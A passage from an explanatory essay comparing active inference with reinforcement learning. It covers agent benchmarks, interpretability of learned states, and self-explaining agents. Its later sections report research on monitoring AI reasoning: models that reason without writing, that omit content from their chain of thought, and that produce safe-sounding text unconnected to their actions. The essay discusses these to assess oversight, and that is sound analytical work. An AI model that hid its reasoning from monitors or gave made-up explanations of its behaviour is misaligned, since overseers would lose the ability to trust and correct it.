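the expected reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions varied. Given a choice between turning left for one point and turning right for none, such an agent turns left with probability 0.73. A softmax over log preferences gives exactly the same number.

Active inference differs from control as inference by encoding reward in the distribution over outcomes and by giving a bonus for information rather than for varied actions. Da Costa and colleagues say that control as inference minimises risk but not ambiguity.

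A preferred distribution can also serve as a goal in two ways. An agent can maximise the expected log preference, Σ Q(o | π) ln C(o), which is ordinary reward maximisation with ln C as the reward. Or it can try to match the distribution, by minimising

KL[Q(o | π) ‖ C(o)] = −Σ Q(o | π) ln C(o) − H[Q(o | π)].

The extra term H rewards variety in the outcomes. Beren Millidge, who worked on the derivation of expected free energy, calls an objective without this term an evidence objective and one with it a divergence objective. He attributes the curiosity of active inference agents to the divergence objective.

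A maximiser and a matcher can choose different plans. Suppose the robot can drive to a charger that is always free or to one that is occupied 5 per cent of the time. The expected log preference is −0.05 for the first charger and −0.20 for the second, so a maximiser picks the first. The divergence is 0.05 for the first and zero for the second, whose outcomes exactly match the probabilities in the preference table, so a matcher picks the second. If the engineer had written 0.7 instead of 0.95, the matcher's ideal charger would be occupied 30 per cent of the time.

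Someone reading table C therefore has to know which kind of agent uses it. The 0.95 expresses how much better charging is than not charging if the agent is a maximiser, but a target frequency if it is a matcher. An agent that minimises expected free energy can behave either way depending on its model, even with the same failure rate and preferences. If the robot's model includes a hidden state for "charger occupied", and the robot finds out on arrival, ambiguity is zero and the unreliable charger scores 0, the best possible score. If the model treats the same failures as unexplained noise, ambiguity adds 0.20 to the score, and the robot prefers the reliable charger.

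### A maze with money in it

Da Costa and colleagues argue that their objective still improves on maximising reward alone. Their example is another T-shaped maze, in which the agent makes two moves. One upper arm pays $1,000 for each step spent there and the other costs $1,000. The agent starts in the middle, and a cue at the bottom shows which arm pays. Unlike the agent in the cheese maze, this one can leave an arm after entering it.

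Three agents can each stay in the middle, read a cue or try an arm. The active inference agent reads the cue, then goes to the money, and always ends with $1,000. For the agent that maximises expected reward, every first move is worth $0 on average, so it moves at random, and a quarter of the time it stays in the middle and learns nothing. The third agent maximises reward plus information. It never stays in the middle, but it values trying an arm as much as reading the cue, so it ends with $2,000, $1,000 or nothing.

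The second agent does badly because it looks only one step ahead. Over both moves, reading the cue is worth $1,000, since the agent can then go straight to the money. Trying an arm is also worth $1,000, because the first move earns nothing on average but the agent then knows where to get $1,000 on the second. Staying in the middle is worth nothing. An agent that plans both moves and allows for what it will learn therefore never stays in the middle, even without a bonus for information.

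The contrast with the third agent is harder to explain. The cue and the arms are equally informative. If the dollar amounts serve directly as log preferences, a possible $1,000 gain and a possible $1,000 loss also cancel, so the cue and the arms have the same expected free energy. The active inference agent can favour the cue only if its preferences give more weight to losing $1,000 than to winning it, and somebody has to specify that weighting.

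Da Costa and colleagues show that the same kind of adjustment works for the other two agents. If standing in the middle costs them $1 and the loss is counted as $1,001, both behave exactly like the active inference agent. They object that nobody knows whether the right figure is $1,001 or $1,005, and that the choice could have unexpected effects in a complicated environment. This is a fair objection to reward design, but specifying preferences requires the same decisions, as the arrows in the cheese maze showed.

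De Vries also objects that in standard reinforcement learning the reward lies outside the agent's inference, so the agent has no principled way to resolve doubt about whether the reward is correct. In active inference the preferences are part of the model, and the agent can learn their parameters from experience. This would be valuable if the experience included what people want, but it may not. A robot that learns its preferences by counting outcomes can come to prefer a flat battery. De Vries acknowledges that Bayesian reinforcement learning and other methods already represent uncertainty and support exploration, but he complains that engineers add these features separately, whereas active inference includes them in one objective.

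### Millidge's verdict

Millidge began a doctorate hoping that active inference would fix some shortcomings of reinforcement learning, and finished it thinking that the two are nearly the same. At the start, active inference agents could solve only small grid worlds, because their models were tables. Millidge replaced the tables with deep neural networks and got results much like those of deep reinforcement learning. Millidge concluded that the range of problems an agent can solve depends on how flexible its model is, and hardly at all on whether its goal is written as a reward or as a preference.

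Millidge finds the remaining difference, over how reward enters the model, theoretically interesting but unimportant in practice. Algorithms from either approach can be used in the other. An engineer can make a reinforcement learning agent curious by adding a bonus, without a theory of why the bonus belongs there. Millidge still thinks the Bayesian view is useful for AI alignment, since many feared failures involve a system that ignores its uncertainty about what its goals should be. Millidge also supports efforts to scale up structured models.

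Millidge's judgement is based on the literature up to about 2021, so later systems can test it. If it is right, the systems that perform well should do so because of their models, and removing the information bonus shouldn't reduce their performance much.

### AXIOM and its ten games

The best-documented success is a game-playing agent called AXIOM, which researchers at VERSES built with colleagues at three universities. *AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent that uses no neural networks. It learns four linked models from the screen, one frame at a time:

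- one groups pixels into objects by colour and position;
- one sorts the objects into types by colour and shape;
- one describes each object's motion as a switch between simple patterns, such as falling or bouncing;
- one learns how the objects' positions, the agent's actions and the points it scores go together, for example that missing the ball loses points.

When no existing component explains a new frame well, AXIOM adds a new one. Every 500 frames it looks for components it can merge, which lets it generalise from a few events to a rule. To plan, it simulates many sequences of actions and scores each on expected reward and information gain. The game supplies the reward, so AXIOM is a reward-seeking agent with a learned model and an information bonus.

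The team also wrote the benchmark, a set of ten games with plain coloured shapes, designed so that people could solve each one within minutes. Each agent had 10,000 steps. The two competitors were BBF, an efficient agent that learns without a world model, and DreamerV3, which learns one. Both ran at close to their published settings, and the paper reports no tuning of either to the new games. The table shows average total reward over ten runs, and its last column gives the results for AXIOM without the information bonus.

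| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM, no information bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

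AXIOM beats both competitors in six games, by a large margin in Gold and Hunt, and ties with the better one in two. According to the paper's text, AXIOM is level or ahead in every game, but its average is below both competitors' in Cross and Drive. The team confirmed that, in games where the competitors seemed to play at random, they improved when given more than 10,000 steps. The result is therefore about speed of learning, where AXIOM is impressive.

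The last column bears on Millidge's verdict. Without the information bonus, AXIOM's average rises in eight of the ten games, but the rise is clearly larger than the spread between runs only in Cross and Drive. This version has a higher average than both competitors in nine games. The team explains that the bonus draws the agent towards situations that are informative but lose points. The bonus did help in Bounce. Overall, AXIOM seems to learn quickly because its designers built in the assumption that the world consists of objects that move smoothly and occasionally collide. The paper lists as its main limitation that the agent did not discover such assumptions itself.

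AXIOM is also small, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It updates its model in 18 milliseconds, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3. But planning takes AXIOM another 252 to 534 milliseconds per step, and BBF doesn't plan. In total, AXIOM takes two to four times as long per step as BBF, and about a quarter to a half as long as DreamerV3, which also plans.

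### An information bonus that discouraged learning

A less successful agent shows how much can depend on the exact form of the bonus. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues built a deep active inference agent one part at a time, so that they could tell which part caused any failure. The first part compressed images into hidden states, the second predicted how those states change, and the third, a "critic", estimated the value of each action.

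The task was to move squares to the bottom left corner of an image, and ellipses and hearts to the bottom right. An agent's score depended on where the shape crossed the bottom edge, and it lost a point if the shape hadn't crossed within 50 moves. After 500,000 rounds of training, the agent that maximised reward scored 0.99 and the agent that minimised expected free energy scored −0.02. The second agent had learned to press "down" almost every time, whatever the shape.

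The only difference between the two agents was the epistemic term. In the version of expected free energy that most deep agents use, this term compares the hidden state the agent predicted with the state it infers after looking. The agent lowers its expected free energy by keeping the two close, so it does better when it sees what it expected. Pressing "down" every time made the future easy to predict and lost no points on average. In a further test, Champion and colleagues trained agents on reward alone for 200,000 rounds and then mixed in the epistemic term. A weight of 1 per cent was enough to cut their reward drastically.

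They also raised the weight on reward, using a larger critic that could handle the larger values. At the ordinary weight, the agent with this critic scored 1.0 when maximising reward and 0.09 when minimising expected free energy. Weighting reward 1,000 times more heavily made active inference's distinctive term negligible, and the scores were then 1.0 and 0.94. At 5,000 times the ordinary weight, they were 0.97 and 0.96.

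This doesn't prove that curiosity is harmful, because the term did not measure curiosity properly. A different deep active inference agent, from 2020, does solve the same task. Champion and colleagues say the right formulation is an open question and report that they struggled to reproduce some published results. The reward-maximising version of their agent did better than three standard reinforcement learning methods, but those methods ran with default settings, so the margin is weak evidence for the rest of the design.

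### A robot that tidies simulated flats

The most ambitious test in robotics also comes from VERSES. *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* (Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) uses the Habitat benchmark, in which a simulated robot with wheels and one arm moves household objects around furnished flats. A hierarchy of models controls the robot. The top level selects what to fetch and where to put it, a middle level changes the angle of approach when a grasp fails, and the lowest level moves the wheels and the arm together.

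| Task | Active inference | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Put five objects in their places | 72.5% | 71% |
| Move groceries between an open fridge and a counter | 77% | 64% |
| Fetch a bowl from a closed drawer and an apple from a closed fridge | 50% | 29% |
| Average | 66.5% | 54.7% |

The baseline is a reinforcement learning system from 2022 that had the best previous results on the benchmark. It needed 100 million training steps for each of seven skills. Pezzato and colleagues instead tuned each skill by hand over a few trials, then tested the robot in flats it hadn't seen.

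It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from active inference because the two systems differ in so many other ways, so the study settles little about how active inference compares with reward maximisation. The team scripted each skill as a fixed sequence of goals, such as gripping the handle, pulling back in a straight line and letting go. The robot had a floor plan and access to the state of the drawers and doors, and it found its routes with A*, a search algorithm from 1968. It could also detect a failed grasp and try again, whereas the baseline's planner ran through its steps without checking whether each one had worked. Grasping was easy for both systems because the simulator attaches any object within 15 centimetres to the gripper. The study does show that people can build a working robot almost entirely from hand-written models, which matters for transparency.

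Both results come from a company with a commercial interest in the approach. VERSES AI (2026) announced on 18 June that it was discontinuing its AI operations and pursuing "strategic alternatives". That decision is poor evidence about the technology. Until other groups repeat the results, however, the field's two strongest performance claims rest on one company's research.

### Models that build their own levels

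A written table becomes unmanageable as the agent's world gets more complex, which has kept most active inference agents small. *From pixels to planning* (2024) described earlier applications as "largely limited to small-scale problems" and proposed renormalising generative models as a remedy. The name comes from a technique in physics for describing a system at coarser and coarser scales.

The method first groups pixels that tend to vary together. Within each group, each distinct pattern becomes a numbered state, so a pair of pixels that shows (0,0), (0,1), (0,1) and (1,1) passes through states 1, 2, 2 and 3. It then records which states follow which. The states and their transitions become the data for the level above, where the same procedure runs over larger areas and longer stretches of time. A high-level state might stand for a whole rally in a game of Pong.

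Two years later, the idea still had not been properly compared with other methods. *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* (Zaghw, Pashea et al., 2026) translated the original MATLAB code into Python and reproduced three demonstrations, including a drone that watches a moving object and a simplified Pong learned from the pixels of random play. The Python program matched the original on every check. The paper states that this shows fidelity to the old code, "not independent validation" of the framework, and lists benchmarking against baselines as a next step. Friston and Da Costa are among its seven authors.

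The translation also showed that the published equations and the program differ. When the agent is unsure of a probability in its tables, the equations average the logarithms of the possible values, while the program takes the logarithm of their average. For a probability that is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, the equations give −1.20 and the program gives −0.69. Neither method is unreasonable, but anyone who used the published equations to predict the agent's beliefs would get slightly wrong answers.

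### How far behind the leading agents

Other work from 2026 mostly finds rough parity with established methods on modest tasks. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) says that active inference agents often match classical reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks. *Active Inference with People* (2026) used active inference to choose a treatment for each participant in an experiment. In simulations, it performed about as well as Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each option with the probability that it is the best, and occasionally did better. Its performance depended on a preference setting that a person has to choose. *JAXbounce* (2026) says that the field still lacks a unifying benchmark for agents with continuous movements, and offers a game resembling Pong as one.

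AXIOM plays games that take a person minutes, while the leading AI agents now do work that takes skilled people more than a day. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that this length was about an hour in March 2025, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

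The comparison is not entirely fair, because METR's tasks are largely software and the models that do them have learned from enormous amounts of text, whereas AXIOM starts each game knowing nothing about it. AXIOM may well learn more from each frame of experience. But the argument for safer AI depends on readable agents that people would choose over opaque ones, and no published active inference system comes close to doing the work people now use the leading models for.

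### Robots with little time and power

De Vries accepts that language models rival or exceed experts at processing documents and writing code, but sees a role for active inference in physical machines, which work under limits that keep changing. A self-driving car may have tens of milliseconds to judge where an oncoming vehicle is heading. A drone that tracks ten targets has about a tenth of its processing capacity for each, and less as the battery runs down. Sensors report at different times or fail, and the number of cyclists nearby varies. Engineers can't prepare a separate program for every combination of these conditions.

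De Vries proposes running the agent's inference as "reactive message passing". The model becomes a network of small units, each handling one relation between a few variables. A unit recalculates only when a message from a neighbour changes, so a new sensor reading affects only the nearby part of the network. If time runs out, the agent acts on its current beliefs. If power runs low, the units exchange fewer messages and the beliefs become less accurate, but the agent keeps working. Perception, learning and planning all use the same kind of calculation, whereas a conventional robot might combine an image network, a planner and a separate motor controller. De Vries suggests that chip designers could therefore build the whole agent from copies of one simple component.

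This is a plausible engineering argument, and the best reason in the recent literature to expect active inference to be useful where reward-trained networks perform poorly. Most of the benefit comes from the message passing, though. A reward maximiser could use the same network to form its beliefs and then choose the action with the highest expected reward. Stopping the message passing early can also make decisions worse. If the delivery robot must turn before the message about the flash reaches the part of the network that plans, it chooses with a belief of 0.5 instead of 0.818, and is as likely to choose wrongly as if it had never looked.

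Besides the lack of large-scale tests, De Vries points to a shortage of tools and engineers. The best available software, an open-source toolbox called RxInfer, isn't yet as robust or well documented as engineers expect, and few people have the necessary mix of skills. The timings for AXIOM, which doesn't use reactive message passing, give some idea of how much progress is still needed. It took between a quarter and half a second for each step of a simple game, on a processor built for data centres.

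## Whether people can read such an agent's beliefs and reasons

Active inference agents plan slowly, but proponents say they have an advantage over faster systems, because a person can look inside one and see why it acted. Albarracin and colleagues call deep neural networks hard to interpret and point out that most of them have no measure of their own confidence. They expect an active inference agent to do better on both counts, for three reasons.

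1. The agent runs on an explicit generative model, so its beliefs, preferences and uncertainty are numbers at known places in its memory.
2. The parts of the model have labels, so a person can tell what each number is about.
3. The agent chooses its actions by a known calculation on these numbers, so an auditor can trace an action back to the beliefs and preferences behind it.

They write that committing to a generative model "dissolves the explainability problem". Their paper proposes a design and reports no experiment, so evidence for this claim has to come from other work.

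Wilson and colleagues restated the argument in 2026 and distinguished two kinds of transparency. An agent has "mechanistic" transparency if every internal variable has a defined role in the calculation, and "semantic" transparency if a person can recognise the variables as beliefs and desires about something. The delivery robot has both. An agent that learns its own model can easily lose semantic transparency while remaining mechanistically transparent.

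### Tracing one turn

An auditor could follow Wilson and colleagues' chain from beliefs to action in the delivery robot's log. Suppose the robot has seen the flash on the left and is choosing whether to drive left or right. Whichever way it drives, it reaches the bay 95 times in 100, and it charges only if it gets there and the charger is there. Its log would contain these numbers.

| Link in the chain | Drive left | Drive right |
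|---|---|---|
| Belief that the charger is on that side | 0.818 | 0.182 |
| Predicted probability of charging | 0.777 | 0.173 |
| Expected free energy, in nats | 0.18 | 2.03 |
| Probability of choosing the plan | 0.86 | 0.14 |

An auditor can also change a number and rerun the calculation. Without the flash, the belief stays at 0.5 and the robot is equally likely to turn either way. If the robot sees the flash but has equal preferences for charging and not charging (0.5 each), it turns left with probability 0.52. The robot therefore turned left because it had seen the flash and wanted to charge, and neither would have been enough alone.

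Albarracin and colleagues are right that, for a model like this, the explanation can't misrepresent the calculation, because it is the calculation. But the auditor has to read the program that ran, since published equations and working code can differ, as they did for the renormalising models. The trace also doesn't explain the numbers in the tables, such as the probability of 0.9 that the robot gave to a flash on the left when the charger is there. If an engineer typed in that number, the auditor can ask them why, but if the robot learned it, the reason lies in the robot's past experience, which the table doesn't record.

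### Named states and learned states

The robot's model has six hidden states. The robot can be at the junction, in the left bay or in the right bay, and the charger can be on the left or the right. An engineer chose and named these states, so "left bay, charger left" means that the robot is in the left bay and the charger is on the left.

Suppose a second robot also has six states, but learned them from its camera images. A neural network sorts each image into one of six numbered states, and training adjusts the network until the model predicts the next image well. The robot's log later shows a belief of 0.82 in state 4, a low expected free energy for driving left, and a left turn. The robot is mechanistically transparent because every number has a known role in the model, but nobody yet knows what state 4 stands for.

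An engineer could go back through the images to find out. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 images in state 4 show the charger on the left, and the other 100 show an orange trolley parked by the left-hand door. The engineer might reasonably label the state "charger left". That label would usually be right, but it would mislead an investigator trying to learn why the robot had driven into a trolley.

The model may also have no state for the charger. A model that learns by predicting images improves its predictions most by tracking whatever changes the most pixels. Morning and evening sunlight might take up two of the six states, while a small charger at the edge of the picture gets none. An engineer then couldn't specify a preference for being at the charger, because preferences can only be set over states that the model contains.

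Albarracin and colleagues' claim about labels therefore describes how people usually write these models and doesn't follow from active inference. They hope to extend it to larger systems through a shared standard for describing objects and places, which they are helping to develop at the IEEE, an engineering body. Such a standard can supply names for things that people list in advance, but people would still need another way to tell which of those things, if any, matches state 4.

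Wilson and colleagues write that explainability improves when each state variable corresponds to a meaningful feature of the environment, citing research on finding interpretable features inside language models. A learned active inference model would then need the same kind of interpretability research as the networks it was meant to improve on. Even their own T-maze model, which has only a handful of states, shows the difficulty. Its hidden states are called State 1, State 2 and State 3, and Wilson and colleagues have to ask, "What is the meaning of these hidden states?" and spend several sentences explaining them.

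Deep active inference agents put more of the calculation inside neural networks. An auditor of Champion and colleagues' shape-sorting agent could read the value that a network gave to the action "down" but could not trace it to a sum over labelled outcomes. AXIOM falls in between. It learns its own object types, but its designers built in the idea of objects, so a person knows what sort of thing each number describes.

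### Recovering a belief from a network

Researchers can try to recover labels afterwards with a probe, a small program trained to guess a fact about the world from a network's internal numbers. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, used probes on a language model that had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. The model learned from text rather than pixels and is not an active inference agent, but reading its beliefs raises the same problem.

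The probes' accuracy depended on which belief they were used to read and when. In situations outside their training data, their accuracy in detecting whether the model was carrying the key fell from 100 per cent before it wrote out its reasoning to 89.5 per cent afterwards. Their accuracy in identifying its exact square fell from 34.8 to 13.1 per cent. The low figures may reflect weak probes as much as vague beliefs, and an auditor would have no simple way to tell which.

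Editing the internal numbers that the probes could read had little effect on what the model did, so information can be present in a network and easy to extract without determining what the network does. The hand-written robot has an advantage here, because its planner uses the same number that an auditor reads. If someone changes that number from 0.818 to 0.5, the robot stops favouring the left.

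Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then walked into the wall anyway. An active inference agent uses a fixed rule to choose actions based on its beliefs, so its actions can't contradict its beliefs in quite this way. It can still make a bad choice if it draws its actions at random, but the log will record how likely that choice was.

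### Tables too large to read

Labels help only if there are few enough for people to read. Suppose the delivery robot moves to a building with a junction and ten bays, and the charger may be in any of the bays. The robot also tracks five battery levels and ten doors that may be open or shut. Its model then has 11 × 10 × 5 × 1,024 = 563,200 states, and a full transition table for a single action has about 317 billion entries, too many for anyone to read even if every entry is accurately labelled.

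Engineers avoid this by splitting the model into factors, with separate tables for the robot's position, the charger, the battery and each door. If the factors don't affect one another, one action needs only 286 numbers. But whether the robot can reach a bay depends on the doors, so some of the tables have to be larger. A well-structured model can stay readable well beyond six states if the world divides into largely independent factors.

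Even specialists sometimes prefer small models. The pymdp library's T-maze has 24 possible combinations of position, reward and context, but Wilson and colleagues wrote their own version with four observations, both to save computation and "to improve clarity".

Wen (2025), who wants active inference to succeed, makes the most direct concession. In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, Wen calls numeric matrices "inherently opaque" in complex environments and considers preferences written that way no more transparent than a neural network's weights. This is perhaps too harsh. An auditor can still read a single entry in a large, accurately labelled table, which isn't possible with network weights. But the auditor has no overview of the table, and so no assurance that the unread entries are harmless.

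### An agent that monitors itself

If people can't read the whole model, perhaps the agent can pick out the part that matters and report it to them. Albarracin and colleagues propose a three-level architecture for this.

At the lowest level, the agent perceives the world and chooses actions, as the delivery robot does. The second level takes the first level's beliefs as its data and infers what the agent is attending to. In this theory, attention means how much weight the agent gives to its observations. The third level does the same with the second level's beliefs, so the agent has beliefs about where its attention is directed. A language model then turns these beliefs into ordinary sentences.

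Attention is worth reporting because it changes what the agent believes. With full weight on the beacon, the flash raises the robot's belief in "left" from 0.5 to 0.818, but with half the weight it raises the belief only to 0.69. An auditor who knew about the flash and the tables but not the weight would calculate the wrong belief.

The second level can be wrong about the first. Suppose the robot attends to the beacon half the time, and ends up confident 80 per cent of the time when it is attending and 30 per cent of the time when it isn't. When the robot is confident, the second level puts the probability that it is attending at 0.8/1.1, or 0.73. If the robot then reports that it was attending, the report is false about a quarter of the time, even though every level has worked correctly. An auditor with access to the program could look up the weight instead.

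Albarracin and colleagues use "transparent" and "opaque" in a philosophical sense that can mislead readers. A mental process is transparent if one sees through it, like a clean window, and opaque if one can examine the process itself. In this sense, introspection makes an agent's processing *more* opaque, meaning more accessible to the agent.

They argue that self-report is possible, citing an earlier simulation of an agent that reported its emotional states. They also acknowledge that a language model is itself a black box. It could make ordinary errors, such as writing "I saw the charger on the left" when the robot's log shows that it saw only a flash and was 82 per cent sure. For a six-state model, a fixed template would avoid this by inserting the logged numbers into a prepared sentence. A language model becomes useful when the agent's model is too large for templates, which is also when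 people are least able to check what the language model writes.

### Explanations that the agent makes up

In *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference*, Parr and Pezzulo (2021) built a small agent that answers questions about its own behaviour without a language model. After it solves a T-maze with a cue, someone asks it to explain its first or second move.

The agent's model has a fast level for moving through the maze and handling words, and a slow level that tracks whether the agent is solving the maze, hearing the question or answering it. The slow level also holds the two moves and the location of the reward. Combinations of these determine which words fill a fixed sentence pattern. In the simulation, the agent went to the cue, learned that the reward was on the right and collected it. When asked about its first move, it answered that it had not known where the reward was and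 had explored the cue. When asked about its second, it said that it had known and had gone to get the reward. The record of its beliefs confirms both answers.

But the agent infers these reasons from what it did, much as an outsider would, instead of looking up its old calculations. If the first move was to the cue, the model predicts the words "did not know" and "explored". It treats going straight to the reward as a sign that the agent knew where the reward was, so an agent that guessed correctly would tend to explain that it had known the location.

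Parr and Pezzulo accept this consequence and describe explanation as confabulation that evidence constrains to a greater or lesser extent. To show what happens without the constraint, they questioned an agent that had never entered the maze. Its first answer made no sense, since it said that it had not known where the reward was and had gone straight to it on the left. When they asked again, after it had heard its first answer, it gave a fully consistent but entirely made-up account in which it had guessed wrong.

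The model could not answer "I don't know". Parr and Pezzulo suggest adding this option, but warn that it is hard because an agent would first have to judge its own ignorance correctly, and people are poor at that too.

Explaining also changed the agent's beliefs, because it treated its own words as evidence. Even the agent that had solved the maze became surer of some facts while answering. An investigator should therefore copy the agent's beliefs before asking it anything.

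The experiment supports the claim that people can read an active inference agent's beliefs, but it weakens the case for relying on the agent to explain itself. Parr and Pezzulo could tell the true explanations from the invented ones because the agent's beliefs were recorded in a model they had written. Someone who heard only the answers could not have done so, and the agent's ability to explain itself added nothing to the safeguard the record provided.

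### Beliefs written as sentences

In Wen's design, a language model holds the four parts of the generative model as sentences instead of unreadable tables of numbers. Wen's examples come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

| Part | What it becomes | Wen's example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
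| A, likelihood | A hypothesis about what a state would look like | If the pattern has diagonal symmetry, matching elements should appear across the diagonal |
| B, transitions | A short causal story | Applying "rotate" turns the pattern 90 degrees clockwise and keeps its structure |
| C, preferences | A statement of value | Keep the solution simple, with 95 per cent confidence, and satisfy every test case |
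| D, initial beliefs | A starting assumption | Most of these puzzles involve geometric changes that preserve the core pattern |

Many agents of this kind work together. Higher agents pass preferences down to lower ones, with human values at the top, and lower agents pass their errors back up. Wen also argues that the design would make agents more willing to accept correction.

This could solve the labelling problem, since a belief written as a sentence comes with its own description. It also makes the agents' messages to one another readable, so a supervisor could follow how a task moves between them without probing any network. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make the best general argument for such systems in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They point out that AI systems that "think" in human language give people an unusual chance to spot an intention to misbehave, but they call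 that chance fragile and accept that some misbehaviour will go undetected.

The entry "charging: 0.95" has an exact effect on the score of every plan, but a preference written as a sentence does not. For example, "Keep the solution simple, with 95 per cent confidence" leaves unclear what the confidence is in and how much simplicity would make up for a failed test. Both are determined by the language model's weights whenever it compares two plans, so the real preferences are in those weights, which nobody can read.

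In this design, the language model assesses its performance in words instead of calculating free energy in the usual sense. It makes one assessment from each of two versions of the free energy formula (complexity against accuracy, and divergence against evidence) and repeats the exercise until the two agree. Wen offers this as a check on the reasoning. The two formulas are mathematically equal, so correct assessments would agree, but two wrong assessments might also agree because the same model writes both.

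The system can also create agents. An agent that can no longer decide between plans produces specialists, and when errors persist, the system adds agents with different preferences and starting beliefs. Each new agent has its own sentences, so a supervisor has more and more to read.

Wen describes the work as conceptual and reports no experiment, and no test of the design appears to have been published since. Wen also says the assumption that natural language improves transparency may be false, and warns that models may learn to produce safe-sounding text unconnected to their behaviour. One proposed measure for future tests is how human-like an agent's reasoning looks, but this would miss that failure because text can look human and still leave out the reason for an action.

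### What written reasoning leaves out

Wen's design hasn't been built, but many AI systems already write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers have studied how much that writing reveals. Okcu and colleagues interrupted their grid-walking model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move at once. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through. When the model later announced its decision in words, the choice had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). During that stretch, a supervisor reading the reasoning would have thought the model was still deciding.

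Still, when Okcu and colleagues transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the model's choice tended to follow the transplanted text. This supports Wen, since it shows that written reasoning can steer an action. It also suggests a test that the design would have to pass, which is to reverse a sentence in the agent's stated beliefs and see whether its behaviour changes to match. If the behaviour stays the same, the agent was not acting on that stated belief.

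More capable models may rely on the text less. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor such systems are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the report, adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

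One of those properties is the need to write things down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Ifeng Tech), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports the institute's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. A language model that can do this much without writing could also choose a plan in Wen's system for reasons that don't appear in anything it writes.

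Models have also had trouble controlling what their reasoning shows. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this as reassuring, since a model that can't edit its reasoning can't easily hide anything in it. The institute later tested whether models could leave particular content out of their reasoning when told to. According to Ifeng Tech, recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often models leave things out unprompted.

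OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) suggests that the trend will continue. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing, and both reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent.

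None of these studies tested an active inference agent. They are relevant to Wen's proposal because it would run on the same kind of language model, and to Albarracin and colleagues' proposal wherever a language model writes the report. They don't apply to the delivery robot, because its reasons are in its tables whether or not it reports them.

### Whether explanations help people predict or correct an agent

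Reading an agent's reasons is useful for safety only if it helps people do something better, such as predict the agent's next move or find the fault after an accident. No published study appears to have tested whether it helps people in this way with active inference agents. Albarracin and colleagues, Wilson and colleagues, and Parr and Pezzulo all judge explanations without showing them to other people. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of agent.

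In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) observed agents and built a decision tree that imitated them. For each action, they gave the relevant branch of the tree to a language model, which wrote an explanation. In one task, a simulated engineer cleared rubble to reach disaster victims. If the branch included conditions about unexplored rooms but none about visible rubble, the explanation would be that the engineer was exploring. People who read these explanations predicted the agents' next actions more accurately, and found the explanations as helpful for this as a human expert's.

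This result is encouraging for explaining agents' behaviour, but it gives little reason to prefer active inference, because the method needs no access to an agent's internal workings and works just as well on an opaque network. An expert checked 20 explanations of agents that were exploring with a long-term goal and found that 90 per cent described the strategy correctly but only 25 per cent named the goal correctly. Zhang and colleagues also found that laypeople struggle to notice when a language model has made up part of an explanation.

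A study in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning, gave participants a task closer to what an auditor would do with the robot's tables. They watched a simulated robot navigate a building and could ask for details of its floor map that they didn't know. They then judged whether its plan would work and whether it was the best one, and were penalised for wrong answers. Most judged both correctly. People can evidently use a robot's model of the world when the model is a floor map and someone shows them the parts they don't know.

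The robots most similar to active inference agents are those with a "belief-desire-intention" design, which store their beliefs and goals explicitly. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), 33 students and academics rated how useful various explanations of a kitchen robot's behaviour would be, including explanations that listed its current beliefs. Such ratings measure which explanations people prefer, and these may not be the ones that help people predict or correct a robot.

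A proper test of whether people can read an active inference agent's beliefs and reasons would not be expensive. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial that researchers could adapt, in which 70 people tried to identify what had caused an agent to fail, some with explanations and some without. For the delivery robot, researchers could put one wrong number in a table, let the robot make a mistake, and ask participants to find the cause. Some participants would get the log, some a language model's summary of it, and some only a video. Researchers would also have to decide whom to recruit, because Albarracin and colleagues promise readability to an auditor who is "fluent in the operation of such models", and very few of the people who work alongside a delivery robot would have that fluency.

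## Whether such an agent is predictable, cautious and willing to be switched off

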